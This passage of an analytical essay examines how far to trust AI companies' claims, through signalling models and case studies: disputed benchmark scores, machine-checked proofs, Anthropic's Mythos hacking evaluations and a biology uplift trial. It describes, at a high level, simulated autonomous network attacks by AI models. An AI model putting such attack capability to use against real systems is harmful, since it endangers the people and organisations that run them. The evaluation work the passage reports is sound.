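A vague report can still be believable. Suppose the developer calls its model "modest" if it scores below 30 and "powerful" if it scores above 30. Investors who hear "modest" will guess 15, the middle of that range, and those who hear "powerful" will guess 65. A developer whose model scores exactly 30 would like investors to guess 40, which is 25 points from both 15 and 65, so it gains nothing by choosing one word over the other. If the score is lower, "modest" brings the guess closer to what the developer wants,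 and if it is higher, "powerful" does. So the developer has no reason to lie, but investors learn very little.

Sobel and Crawford prove that, under standard assumptions, the sender always ends up dividing the possible values into ranges and reporting, in effect, only which range contains the truth. In the example, a developer that wanted only 5 extra points could use three different words and be believed, while one that wanted 25 or more could say nothing useful. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the sender can reveal everything if both sides want the same thing, but the message conveys no information if their interests are directly opposed.

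A company that wants the highest possible share price, whatever its model can do, tells investors little by calling the model "unprecedented". If the word raised the price, the company would use it for every model, and investors would stop reacting to it.

The assumptions behind cheap talk only partly fit AI companies, because many of their statements could hurt them if false. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, notes that people usually communicate through several channels, and that misreporting hurts the speaker in some of them. An interview about the future of humanity is close to cheap talk, but buyers of shares can sue over a misleading prospectus, and customers will soon find out if a claim about what a model can do today is false.

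The sender in the model also knows the truth, whereas nobody knows what AI will do to the economy by 2035. Even an honest executive can tell investors only what he or she believes. In the model, the receiver knows which way the sender wants to sway them. When Anthropic warns about AI, its critics think it gains from making the danger look large, while Mowshowitz thinks it had reason to make the danger look small in its prospectus. Investors who can't tell who is right don't know whether to adjust Anthropic's warnings down or up.

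### What silence means

Sobel and Crawford's model of cheap talk does not apply when a company can prove what it says. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this model with disclosure games, an approach that the economists Grossman and Milgrom each began in 1981. In these games, a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie about it.

Suppose the developer can now show investors its model's true score, from 0 to 100, at no cost. If no developer showed a score, investors would assume an average of 50, so every developer with a higher score would gain by showing it. Investors would then realise that the silent developers scored between 0 and 50 and assume 25, so those above 25 would show their scores too. This continues until only developers with the very worst scores have nothing to gain by showing them. Investors who follow this reasoning will assume that a developer who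 shows no score has one of the worst.

The same reasoning applies to the claim about software flaws. Suppose the developer could arrange an independent check at no cost and would publish any pass. If no pass appears, the reader's belief should fall from 20% to 3%, the same as after a failed check. The developer's stake does lower belief here, because a company that gains so much from a good result would have published one. A hobbyist with nothing to sell might not have bothered with a check, so a hobbyist's silence would lower belief much less.

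Real AI companies often have good reasons to stay silent. If they publish a working attack on popular software, criminals can use it, and detailed results may reveal methods to rivals. If half of all developers would keep any result private for such reasons, silence should lower the reader's belief only to 12%.

Investors also may not know whether a result exists. If half of all developers have never run the test, and nobody can tell which half, developers with poor scores can stay silent and be mistaken for untested ones. In the example with scores from 0 to 100, investors would treat a silent developer as if it had scored about 41, so only developers with higher scores would disclose them.

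It can be unclear which results a company would want to hide. A model that is very good at breaking into computers will impress a security company and alarm a regulator. If a developer publishes nothing about this ability, its model may be too weak to boast about or strong enough to prompt new rules. The basic disclosure game has a single audience and a single scale from bad to good, so silence can only mean a bad result.

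Finally, readers have to notice when a company doesn't report a test result. The French and Dutch doctors in the previous section hardly reacted to a funding note printed in front of them, so we can't expect newspaper readers to notice an omission. Reporters and regulators can help by asking companies what else they tested.

### How much to discount a claim

The right discount depends on whether outsiders have checked the claim, could check it now, or can't check it yet.

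If competent outsiders have checked a claim and would have reported it if it had failed, the claimant's stake deserves almost no weight. Some claims about AI's abilities and dangers have been checked this way. A reader should ask how many tests there were, who chose which results to publish, and whether the test measured what the company says it did. Passing a test of finding software flaws supports a claim about that ability, but it gives much less support to the statement in Anthropic's prospectus that intelligence is now "something humans can build". The company's stake still counts when judging that larger claim.

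Readers should discount a claim most when outsiders could check it but haven't, because they have only the developer's word and the developer has passed up a chance to offer more. In the example, if checking is free and a developer says its model has the ability but shows no check, the reader should put the probability that the claim is true at about 3%. That probability is 16% if half of all developers would have good reasons to keep their results private. In both cases, the reader should believe the claim less than before the developer made it.

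The discount should be smaller when the claim is new, since outsiders need time to arrange a test. It should disappear if the developer meets the burden, as Wilma did when she cited an independent investigation. The same standard applies to a critic who says a model can't do something but hasn't tested it, although developers control access to their models and may not give it to the critic.

When nobody can yet check a claim, such as one about extinction or the economy of 2035, an interested party's word should change our beliefs very little in either direction. Huang says there is "zero chance" that AI will end humanity. Suppose someone with his stake would say this 95% of the time if it were true and 70% of the time if it were false. His denial should then lower our estimate of the risk from 20% to about 16%. A warning from someone with an equally strong stake on the other side would raise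 it back to 20%.

This leaves us with what we believed before either of them spoke, not with the belief that the danger is small. We still have to base that earlier belief on arguments and evidence that don't depend on the speaker's word. People who stop listening once they have shown that a warning serves someone's interests skip this step.

A claim that an ordinary person cannot check today may become easy to check later. Goldman's example is a prediction of an eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. In 2000 an ordinary person could only guess whether it was true, but on that day anyone in the city will be able to see whether it happens. People who are repeatedly right about such predictions earn trust in their next one, whatever they gain from it.

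Hu and Ho reach a similar conclusion in *Common sense reasoning about credibility*, using a mathematical model of a listener who tries to work out the truth and the speaker's motives at the same time. The listener can do this rationally only by starting from some knowledge shared with the speaker. For AI, that knowledge could come from claims that outsiders have already checked.

A good record on one question may not carry over to another. The heads of AI companies predicted the speed of recent progress more accurately than the median expert, which is a reason to take their next forecast of progress seriously. It is a much weaker reason to accept their estimates of the risk of extinction, which also depends on what governments do and whether engineers can control the systems they build. Those estimates would be easier to judge if the people who make them also made shorter-term predictions.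 Somebody who thinks AI will probably kill everyone within a decade could name abilities or failures that should appear by next year, and somebody who calls the danger hype could name some that should not appear by then.

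## Capability claims that outsiders have checked

AI companies often announce what a model can do on the day they launch it, when customers and investors are paying most attention. Outsiders tested some of the best-known claims the same day, but took a year to correct others. Reporters write about claims that astonish people or turn out to be wrong, so we can't use these cases to calculate how often AI companies are right. They are more useful for finding out why a company's figure differs from an outsider's.

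### A bar exam and a mathematics test

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model scored "around the top 10% of test-takers" on a simulated bar exam, the test that most people must pass to practise law in the United States. Researchers outside the company, some of whom worked at Illinois Tech, made the same claim. The university's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* also put GPT-4 in the 90th percentile.

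A percentile depends on who else took the exam. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that GPT-4's 90th-percentile ranking roughly matched results from February sittings in Illinois. Many February candidates are retaking the exam after failing in July, and they score well below the average candidate. Compared with July candidates, GPT-4 was in about the 69th percentile overall and the 48th on the essays, according to Tech Brew (2024). Compared with first-time candidates, Martínez's estimate was the 62nd percentile, according to the Tech Tribune's *MIT*.

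VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the earlier researchers rejected his conclusion. Neither side disputes that GPT-4's score of 297 was high enough to pass in every state that uses the exam. But on the July comparison, about three in ten candidates did better than GPT-4, rather than one in ten. The journal published this correction a year after the launch.

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI said that o3, a model designed to reason at length before it answers, had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's funding of the test became public the same day. The public could first use o3 four months later, in April 2025. Epoch tested the released model that month and found that it solved about 10% of the problems, according to Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*.

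Part of the gap may come from the questions, because Epoch used a newer set of 290 problems, while the earlier set had 180. The model had also changed. BusinessGhana quotes the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that had tested the early o3 on its own puzzles, as saying that every released version was smaller than the one it had tested. An OpenAI employee said the company had adjusted the released model for speed and practical use. So the December figure may have been accurate for a model that customers never received, but anyone who took it to describe the product would have been misled.

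Epoch's lower figure was a poor predictor of later scores. Crouse (2025) noted within days, in *OpenAI's o3*, that newer OpenAI models already did better on the same test. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath.

### GPT-6 Astra and the unfamiliar games

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and said the model had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. This benchmark is a set of unfamiliar games, all of which people can solve. The games come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it.

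The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested Astra itself. Its write-up, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives two results, one for each way it connected the model to the games. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the foundation's standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

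The set-up affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. With OpenAI's context management, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning set to "none", while on the standard set-up it scored from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on the reasoning setting.

OpenAI can fairly say that a person playing a new game remembers what they were thinking a moment ago, so a test that removes this memory understates what its product can do. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) made this case on July 29, five weeks before the launch. ARC Prize answers that a shared set-up allows a fair comparison between companies, and that a future AGI should be able to solve the games without special help. The two figures measure different things, and a customer who will use Astra through OpenAI's own system may care more about the higher one.

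Comparing scores from different set-ups can mislead. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although only Sol's score came from the standard set-up. The Next Web admits that it made this mistake too. On the standard set-up, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

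ARC Prize also confirmed that, with OpenAI's context management, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels. Before launching the benchmark, ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer moves than AI, so in this case an outside tester had underestimated AI. ARC Prize called Astra "a noticeable step-function change" but did not claim that it was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

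### Proofs that a computer can check

In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, replied that he lists a problem as open when he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that mathematicians had already published, which is useful to them but isn't the same as solving the problems. The executive withdrew the claim.

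OpenAI gave much better evidence for its mathematical claims in 2026. On October 6 it published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They offered full or partial solutions to problems in 372 groups. Many came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check whether each step of a proof follows from the ones before. OpenAI was raising money that autumn, so it had a strong interest in impressing people.

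If a proof passes Lean, this interest has no bearing on whether the theorem is true. In Yudkowsky's terms, the proof screens off its author. A human reviewer may miss a mistake in a long proof or trust a famous author, but Lean rejects the proof if any step fails, whoever wrote it, and anyone with the file can rerun the check.

Selective disclosure also matters less, because repeated attempts won't get a false theorem past Lean unless Lean itself has a fault. But a company that publishes only its successes can still mislead readers about how often its model succeeds. When OpenAI presented ten earlier results in the summer, Willison (2026) remarked that it had not said how many other problems it had tried. In October, OpenAI did say how many problems it had tried. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the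 company gave the model about 4,000. That is roughly one published group of results for every 11 problems, though a group can cover more than one problem.

Lean doesn't check whether the statement it has verified is the one people care about. A company could prove an easier theorem and give it a famous name, so somebody has to read the statement. A proof file can also contain extra assumptions, or a placeholder that lets Lean accept a step without proof. Experts can check for both much faster than they can follow a whole proof.

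On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He released 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the organisation that develops Lean and the one that supports its mathematics library certified that the statement and the proof were correct, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Alpöge admits that he doesn't fully understand the parts Claude worked out. Anthropic had set its share price two days before the announcement, so the result came too late to raise what buyers paid in the sale, although it could still affect the price afterwards.

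OpenAI claimed on October 26 to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Five outside physicists assembled by OpenAI checked whether the statement in Lean, a proof-checking language, matched the problem. They said on November 10 that they were satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, but that they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which was not yet public.

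A company representative told Retraction Watch that OpenAI had published about half of the October results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Within a day of releasing the results, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Three is a small share of 722, but outsiders had hardly begun to read the manuscripts.

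### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, which they call a blowup. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for an answer. On September 8, 2026, five days after the release of Astra began, OpenAI told reporters on a call that an internal model had found a blowup. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, complained that outsiders had nothing to examine. OpenAI soon published a paper and a Lean version of the proof, so outsiders no longer had to rely on its word.

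In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the proof was technically correct. The Clay institute said on September 11 that the problem had "apparently been settled", but that its own review would be "deliberately unhurried". The institute requires a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to have won general acceptance, so it can't formally recognise this one before autumn 2028. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize.

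The Lean check supports OpenAI's theorem but not everything in the accompanying paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with an example from school algebra. They gave Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The statement is true, but the proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the original expression is 1. When they asked Astra to write the argument in Lean, it produced a proof with the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and Lean accepted it. This confirmed that the theorem is true, even though the proof they had given Astra was wrong.

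Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. One step in the paper limits the size of a function using four extra derivatives, which measure how quickly something changes. The closest step in the Lean code needs five, so it proves a weaker result. Elsewhere, the paper and the code use different arguments to reach different limits on an effect of the fluid's pressure. Because the written proof differs from the Lean version, it needs ordinary human review.

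This is a much smaller problem than a false theorem. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

#### Importance

OpenAI's proof relies on an outside force that acts on the fluid, much as stirring does. Clay's official statement of the problem allows this, but many mathematicians also want to know whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force, and OpenAI left that question open. Lean can confirm the version with a force but can't measure how much that version matters.

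The proof may also be less valuable because people can't easily learn from it. Researchers had hoped that work on the problem would produce better tools for understanding turbulence. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told NPR that it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the 166-page paper. This could change if readers simplify the argument or use parts of it elsewhere.

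On November 20, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who studies fluid equations at New York University, went further with a 79-page paper that claims a blowup with no outside force. They had not yet released numerical data that outsiders need to check a key step, so for now this stronger result has less support than OpenAI's.

#### Originality

Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year, using AI tools from OpenAI and Anthropic, and released their own results hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster says OpenAI began its effort after hearing about theirs. According to Scientific American, he alleges that this news led OpenAI to concentrate on the version with an outside force. He also asked whether OpenAI's model had learned from drafts the pair kept in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

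OpenAI says its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before its release. At first it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). It later said an internal investigation had established that Buckmaster's Codex prompts could not have influenced the system in any way.

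Outsiders can't repeat that investigation the way they can a Lean check, so OpenAI's interest in the credit is relevant again. The other side has interests too, since Buckmaster wants credit for his work and Alpöge's employer competes with OpenAI. Dated drafts and records of what the model received during training would be better evidence than either side's word.

The Erdős claim failed on originality too. The solutions GPT-5 found could have been correct, and Lean would have accepted correct versions of them, but it would not have shown that someone else had published them first. OpenAI's newer mathematical claims are less likely to contain mathematical errors than the one it withdrew, but outsiders still have to search the literature to find out what is new.

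### A disputed discovery and an internal measure

Biology has no equivalent of Lean. On September 23, 2026, a month before its prospectus, Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a research group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

If the group is right, the enzyme system may be as real and important as Anthropic said, but Claude contributed less than a reader of the announcement would assume. The word "helped" fits either account. The researchers also have an interest in the credit, so their objection isn't conclusive. A laboratory could test whether the enzymes work, but showing what Claude added would require the group's earlier records and its exchanges with the model.

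Anthropic's main claim about its own research is harder to check. On September 17 it said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Humans supervise the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who led each piece. Outsiders haven't seen enough of the work to repeat the rating. A different definition of "leads" could produce a very different figure.

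In one of its system cards, the technical reports it publishes with new models, Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. That is compatible with the 26%, which many readers will take to mean that AI is greatly accelerating Anthropic's research. If Claude finished its 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would take 74% of the time, so the pace would rise by about 35%, well short of doubling. The actual gain could be smaller, because people have to check what Claude does, or larger, if Claude also speeds up the work that people lead.

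The system card is more modest than the headline figure, but it isn't an independent check either. An outside evaluator could learn more by taking a sample of projects, rating who led each one without using Claude to do the rating, and comparing how long the projects took with how long similar work took a year earlier.

### How the claims turned out

| Claim | Timing | Who checked it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
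| GPT-4 is in the top 10% on the bar exam | At launch, March 2023 | Martínez, a year later | Reduced to about the 69th percentile against July candidates |
| o3 solves 25% of FrontierMath | Four months before release | Epoch AI | Reduced to about 10% for the released model |
| Astra scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | At launch, September 2026 | ARC Prize, the same day | Confirmed with OpenAI's context management; 62.7% on the standard set-up |
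| A fluid can blow up under an outside force | Five days after Astra's launch | Mathematicians, with the help of Lean | Theorem confirmed, pending Clay's review; written proof still needs review |
| The Riemann hypothesis is true | Two days after Anthropic priced its shares | Two organisations that support Lean | Confirmed |
| Yang–Mills theory has a sound basis | During OpenAI's fundraising | Five outside physicists, with the help of Lean | Confirmed; written proof unreleased |
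| GPT-5 solved open Erdős problems | Two months after launch | Thomas Bloom | Withdrawn |
| Results in three of the 722 manuscripts | During OpenAI's fundraising | OpenAI, after publication | Withdrawn |
| Claude helped to discover an enzyme system | A month before Anthropic's prospectus | Disputed by the Copenhagen group | Reduced, if the group's account is right |
| Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research | Six weeks before the prospectus | Nobody outside | Uncheckable for now |

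Almost every claim in the table, including the ones that outsiders confirmed, came from someone who had something to gain at the time. A reader who rejected them all for that reason would have been wrong about three major results in mathematics. Where checking reduced a claim, nobody showed that a company had invented a score. The GPT-4 percentile came from a weak comparison group, and the o3 score came from a different model and perhaps an easier set of questions. To find such problems, a reader has to ask what the company measured and what it compared the result with, because suspicion of its motives would not reveal them.

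How soon a claim is checked also matters. ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores on launch day, so buyers could know that the result depended on the set-up. GPT-4's customers had a year to repeat "top 10%" before the journal published the correction, and by then OpenAI had already benefited from the claim.

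## Danger claims that outsiders have checked

A claim that an AI system is dangerous usually includes a claim about what the system can do, and outsiders can test that part much as they test a mathematics score. The claim about harm is harder to test, because harm also depends on who uses the system and what defences they meet. Anthropic's April 2026 warning about Claude Mythos Preview included both kinds of claim.

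### The Mythos warning

In *Project Glasswing* (April 7, 2026), Anthropic said that Mythos had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It predicted that such abilities would soon spread to less careful people, and that the fallout "could be severe". It therefore withheld Mythos from the public and gave it to 11 large organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws in their software before criminals found them. Anthropic offered these organisations up to $100 million of free use and would charge them after that, so it was also introducing a product.

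Anthropic described a few flaws in detail. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in FFmpeg, a video program, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The programs' maintainers had already fixed both, so outsiders could examine them safely. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. A hash lets a company prove later that it had the file when it published the hash, but doesn't show that the file describes a real flaw.

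Simon Willison, an independent software developer, thought the restriction was justified and titled his post that day *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). Fortune (2026) quoted a sceptic, David Lindner, a security chief with 25 years in the industry. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that a writer in the movement had repeated Anthropic's claims about Mythos with almost no analysis. Newport suggested in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that Mythos might be little more than Anthropic's previous model tuned to do well on a few benchmarks. He wanted readers to discount AI companies' claims almost entirely until someone independent had verified them.

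Peter Swire, who teaches cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, said many professors in his field saw Anthropic's Mythos as "pretty much more of the same". In Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, he and Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, accepted that the model was a significant advance but doubted the most alarming predictions. They also pointed out that Anthropic was not the only interested party. Security chiefs and security vendors have reason to stress the worst case, and Martin said organisations rarely lose money "by predicting calamity".

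### Simulated attacks

The UK AI Security Institute had early access to Mythos and published its results by mid-April. It had built a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. These were the institute's own tests, so Newport's suggestion that Anthropic had tuned the model to a few benchmarks doesn't explain the results well.

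The simulated network was an easy target because nobody was defending it, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the testers had given it access to the network at the start. Martin compared the result to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

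The institute described Mythos as "a step up over previous frontier models" at a time when such abilities were already improving quickly. The trade publication Computing made this sound more dramatic in *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The institute's post did not use the word "unprecedented".

On April 30, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) noted that the AI Security Institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos, and that GPT-5.5 was already generally available. The institute then tested a newer version of Mythos and published the results in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The second network in the table, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on industrial equipment.

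| Model | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 attempts | Not solved |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | Not solved |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison. If two models each had a 45% chance of success on each attempt, they would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. So the scores on "The Last Ones" don't prove that the newer Mythos was better than the older one, or that GPT-5.5 was exactly as good as the older Mythos. The better evidence of improvement is that the newer Mythos solved "Cooling Tower", which every earlier model had failed to solve.

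GPT-5.5 undermines the idea that Mythos's hacking abilities were unique, but it also supports Anthropic's prediction that other models would soon have them. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute sees hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. If so, any company that makes its models better at programming will probably make them better at hacking too.

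The institute also measures the length of hacking tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Both Mythos and GPT-5.5 did substantially better than either trend predicted, though the institute had only six tasks of eight hours or more and couldn't tell whether progress had permanently sped up. Past experience therefore underestimated the speed of progress, even though it correctly predicted the direction, which supports a weak version of the novelty claim.

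### Flaws in real software

Anthropic's claim to have found thousands of serious flaws has been harder to confirm, mainly because someone has to examine each one. In May the company published *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the programme that covers its scans of more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. According to the update, Mythos had rated 6,202 of its findings in these projects as serious. Reviewers, nearly all of them at six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of these. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws but only 62.4%, or 1,094, to be serious. Anthropic projected from this that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would prove serious, which assumes that the assessed findings were typical.

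In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier welcomed the discoveries but asked why maintainers had fixed almost none of them, and called Anthropic's refusal to release details "a big problem". At that point, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic estimated it had reported to them. Anthropic said that it was following the industry's usual practice of waiting up to 90 days before disclosing a flaw, and that volunteer maintainers were overwhelmed. The secrecy was reasonable, but it meant that outsiders had to trust Anthropic's totals.

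Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, checked Anthropic's public ledger about five months after the launch. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 2,736 entries out of 26,153 claimed findings. Maintainers had fixed 202 of the flaws, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245. Garrity thought this cast doubt on Anthropic's claim that over 90% of the findings were real. Whether it does depends on the 2,096 flaws that maintainers had heard about but not yet fixed. If they all prove real, Anthropic will have withdrawn only about 9% of the entries, which fits its claim. Among the cases already closed, withdrawals outnumbered fixes, but this may be because maintainers need less time to reject a false report than to repair a real flaw.

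The ledger gives clearer evidence about severity. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude called 91.5% serious and the maintainers only 51.3%. The six security firms had also disagreed with many of Claude's ratings. Mythos evidently finds many real flaws, but Anthropic's early totals overstated how many were serious because they relied on the model's own ratings.

Daniel Stenberg and his team checked a smaller set of findings. Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a data transfer program that runs in billions of phones, cars and televisions. In May he received the results of a Mythos scan, which listed five "confirmed" security flaws. In a post reproduced with *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), he wrote that his team had found only one real security flaw among the five, and that it was minor. Of the other four, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. He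 concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing", since other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl.

Stenberg himself cautioned that earlier tools had already found the easy bugs, and that one program can't show how well Mythos works on others. While testing Mythos, Mozilla found and fixed 271 security flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

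By the end of May, however, Stenberg's team was receiving more than one security report a day, about double the rate of 2025, and the reports were better than ever. Halfway through the release cycle, the team had already confirmed a record 12 flaws. Stenberg attributed the increase to researchers using AI tools in general. So he had good evidence both that AI had made flaws much easier to find and that Mythos was not exceptional.

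Schneier went further than Stenberg and said it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He had written in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) that a smaller, cheaper model was just as good if its user gave it more help. An expert with early access to Mythos told Reuters that AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle "for months if not years". But the expert also said that Mythos found more bugs with less detailed instructions, which makes it easier for less skilled people to use. Reuters' *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) found that many security professionals thought the public response was overblown, though some of them considered the model a real advance.

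None of these checks shows whether the fallout would have been severe if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in April. The absence of a disaster is weak evidence, as it was with GPT-2, because Anthropic restricted the model and its partners fixed flaws. Anthropic has since widened access by letting security professionals apply, from October 6, to use its most capable models, including a later version of Mythos.

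### The ransomware figure

Security companies also publish claims about the danger of AI. In 2025 researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and Safe Security, a company that sells cybersecurity products, published a working paper that attributed about 80% of ransomware attacks to criminals using AI. In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who follows ransomware gangs, objected that the paper gave no evidence that most of them used AI, and MIT withdrew the paper later that year.

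Safe Security had an obvious reason to welcome an alarming figure, but Beaumont knew the gangs well enough to reject the paper on its evidence alone. Most readers didn't, and the university's name probably reassured many of them.

The withdrawal doesn't show that criminals aren't using AI. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity official now at the security company Halcyon, told Reuters in May 2026 that most threats still didn't rely on it. The same month, Google said it had caught a major cybercrime group using AI to find an unknown flaw and planning to exploit it on a large scale, the first such case it had detected.

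### Novices in a laboratory

AI developers and safety researchers have often warned that chatbots could help untrained people make biological weapons. Much of the evidence came from written tests, in which models beat experts on questions about laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) instead tested people doing laboratory work. Of the 153 participants, who had little or no laboratory experience, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading AI models, with the usual safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, everyone attempted tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

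Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The researchers had registered the main measure in advance, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each came from, so selective disclosure and biased scoring are unlikely.

The trial had so few successes that its result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, their trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. If someone initially thought AI was equally likely to double the odds or make no difference, the trial's finding of no significant difference should therefore lower their probability of doubling only from 50% to about 40%. If they had instead considered a tripling of the odds, which the trial had about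 a 73% chance of detecting, their probability of tripling should fall from 50% to about 22%. The trial is fairly good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the others, although chance could explain the gap. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

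The forecasts for the trial were much too high. Subject experts and superforecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. They overestimated how well novices would do and how much AI would help them, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's panels had underestimated AI's progress.

People who couldn't use AI also overrated it. During the trial, the internet group became more confident that AI would have helped them, while the AI group became less confident that it had. Both groups said YouTube was their most useful source.

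These results apply to novices using the models of mid-2025. The participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would have made the work harder, but an expert might have got much more out of the same models. The trial shows that a high score on a written test is not enough to establish the danger, but it can't show that today's models are safe, because developers have released far more capable ones since then.

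### Chimpanzees and scheming

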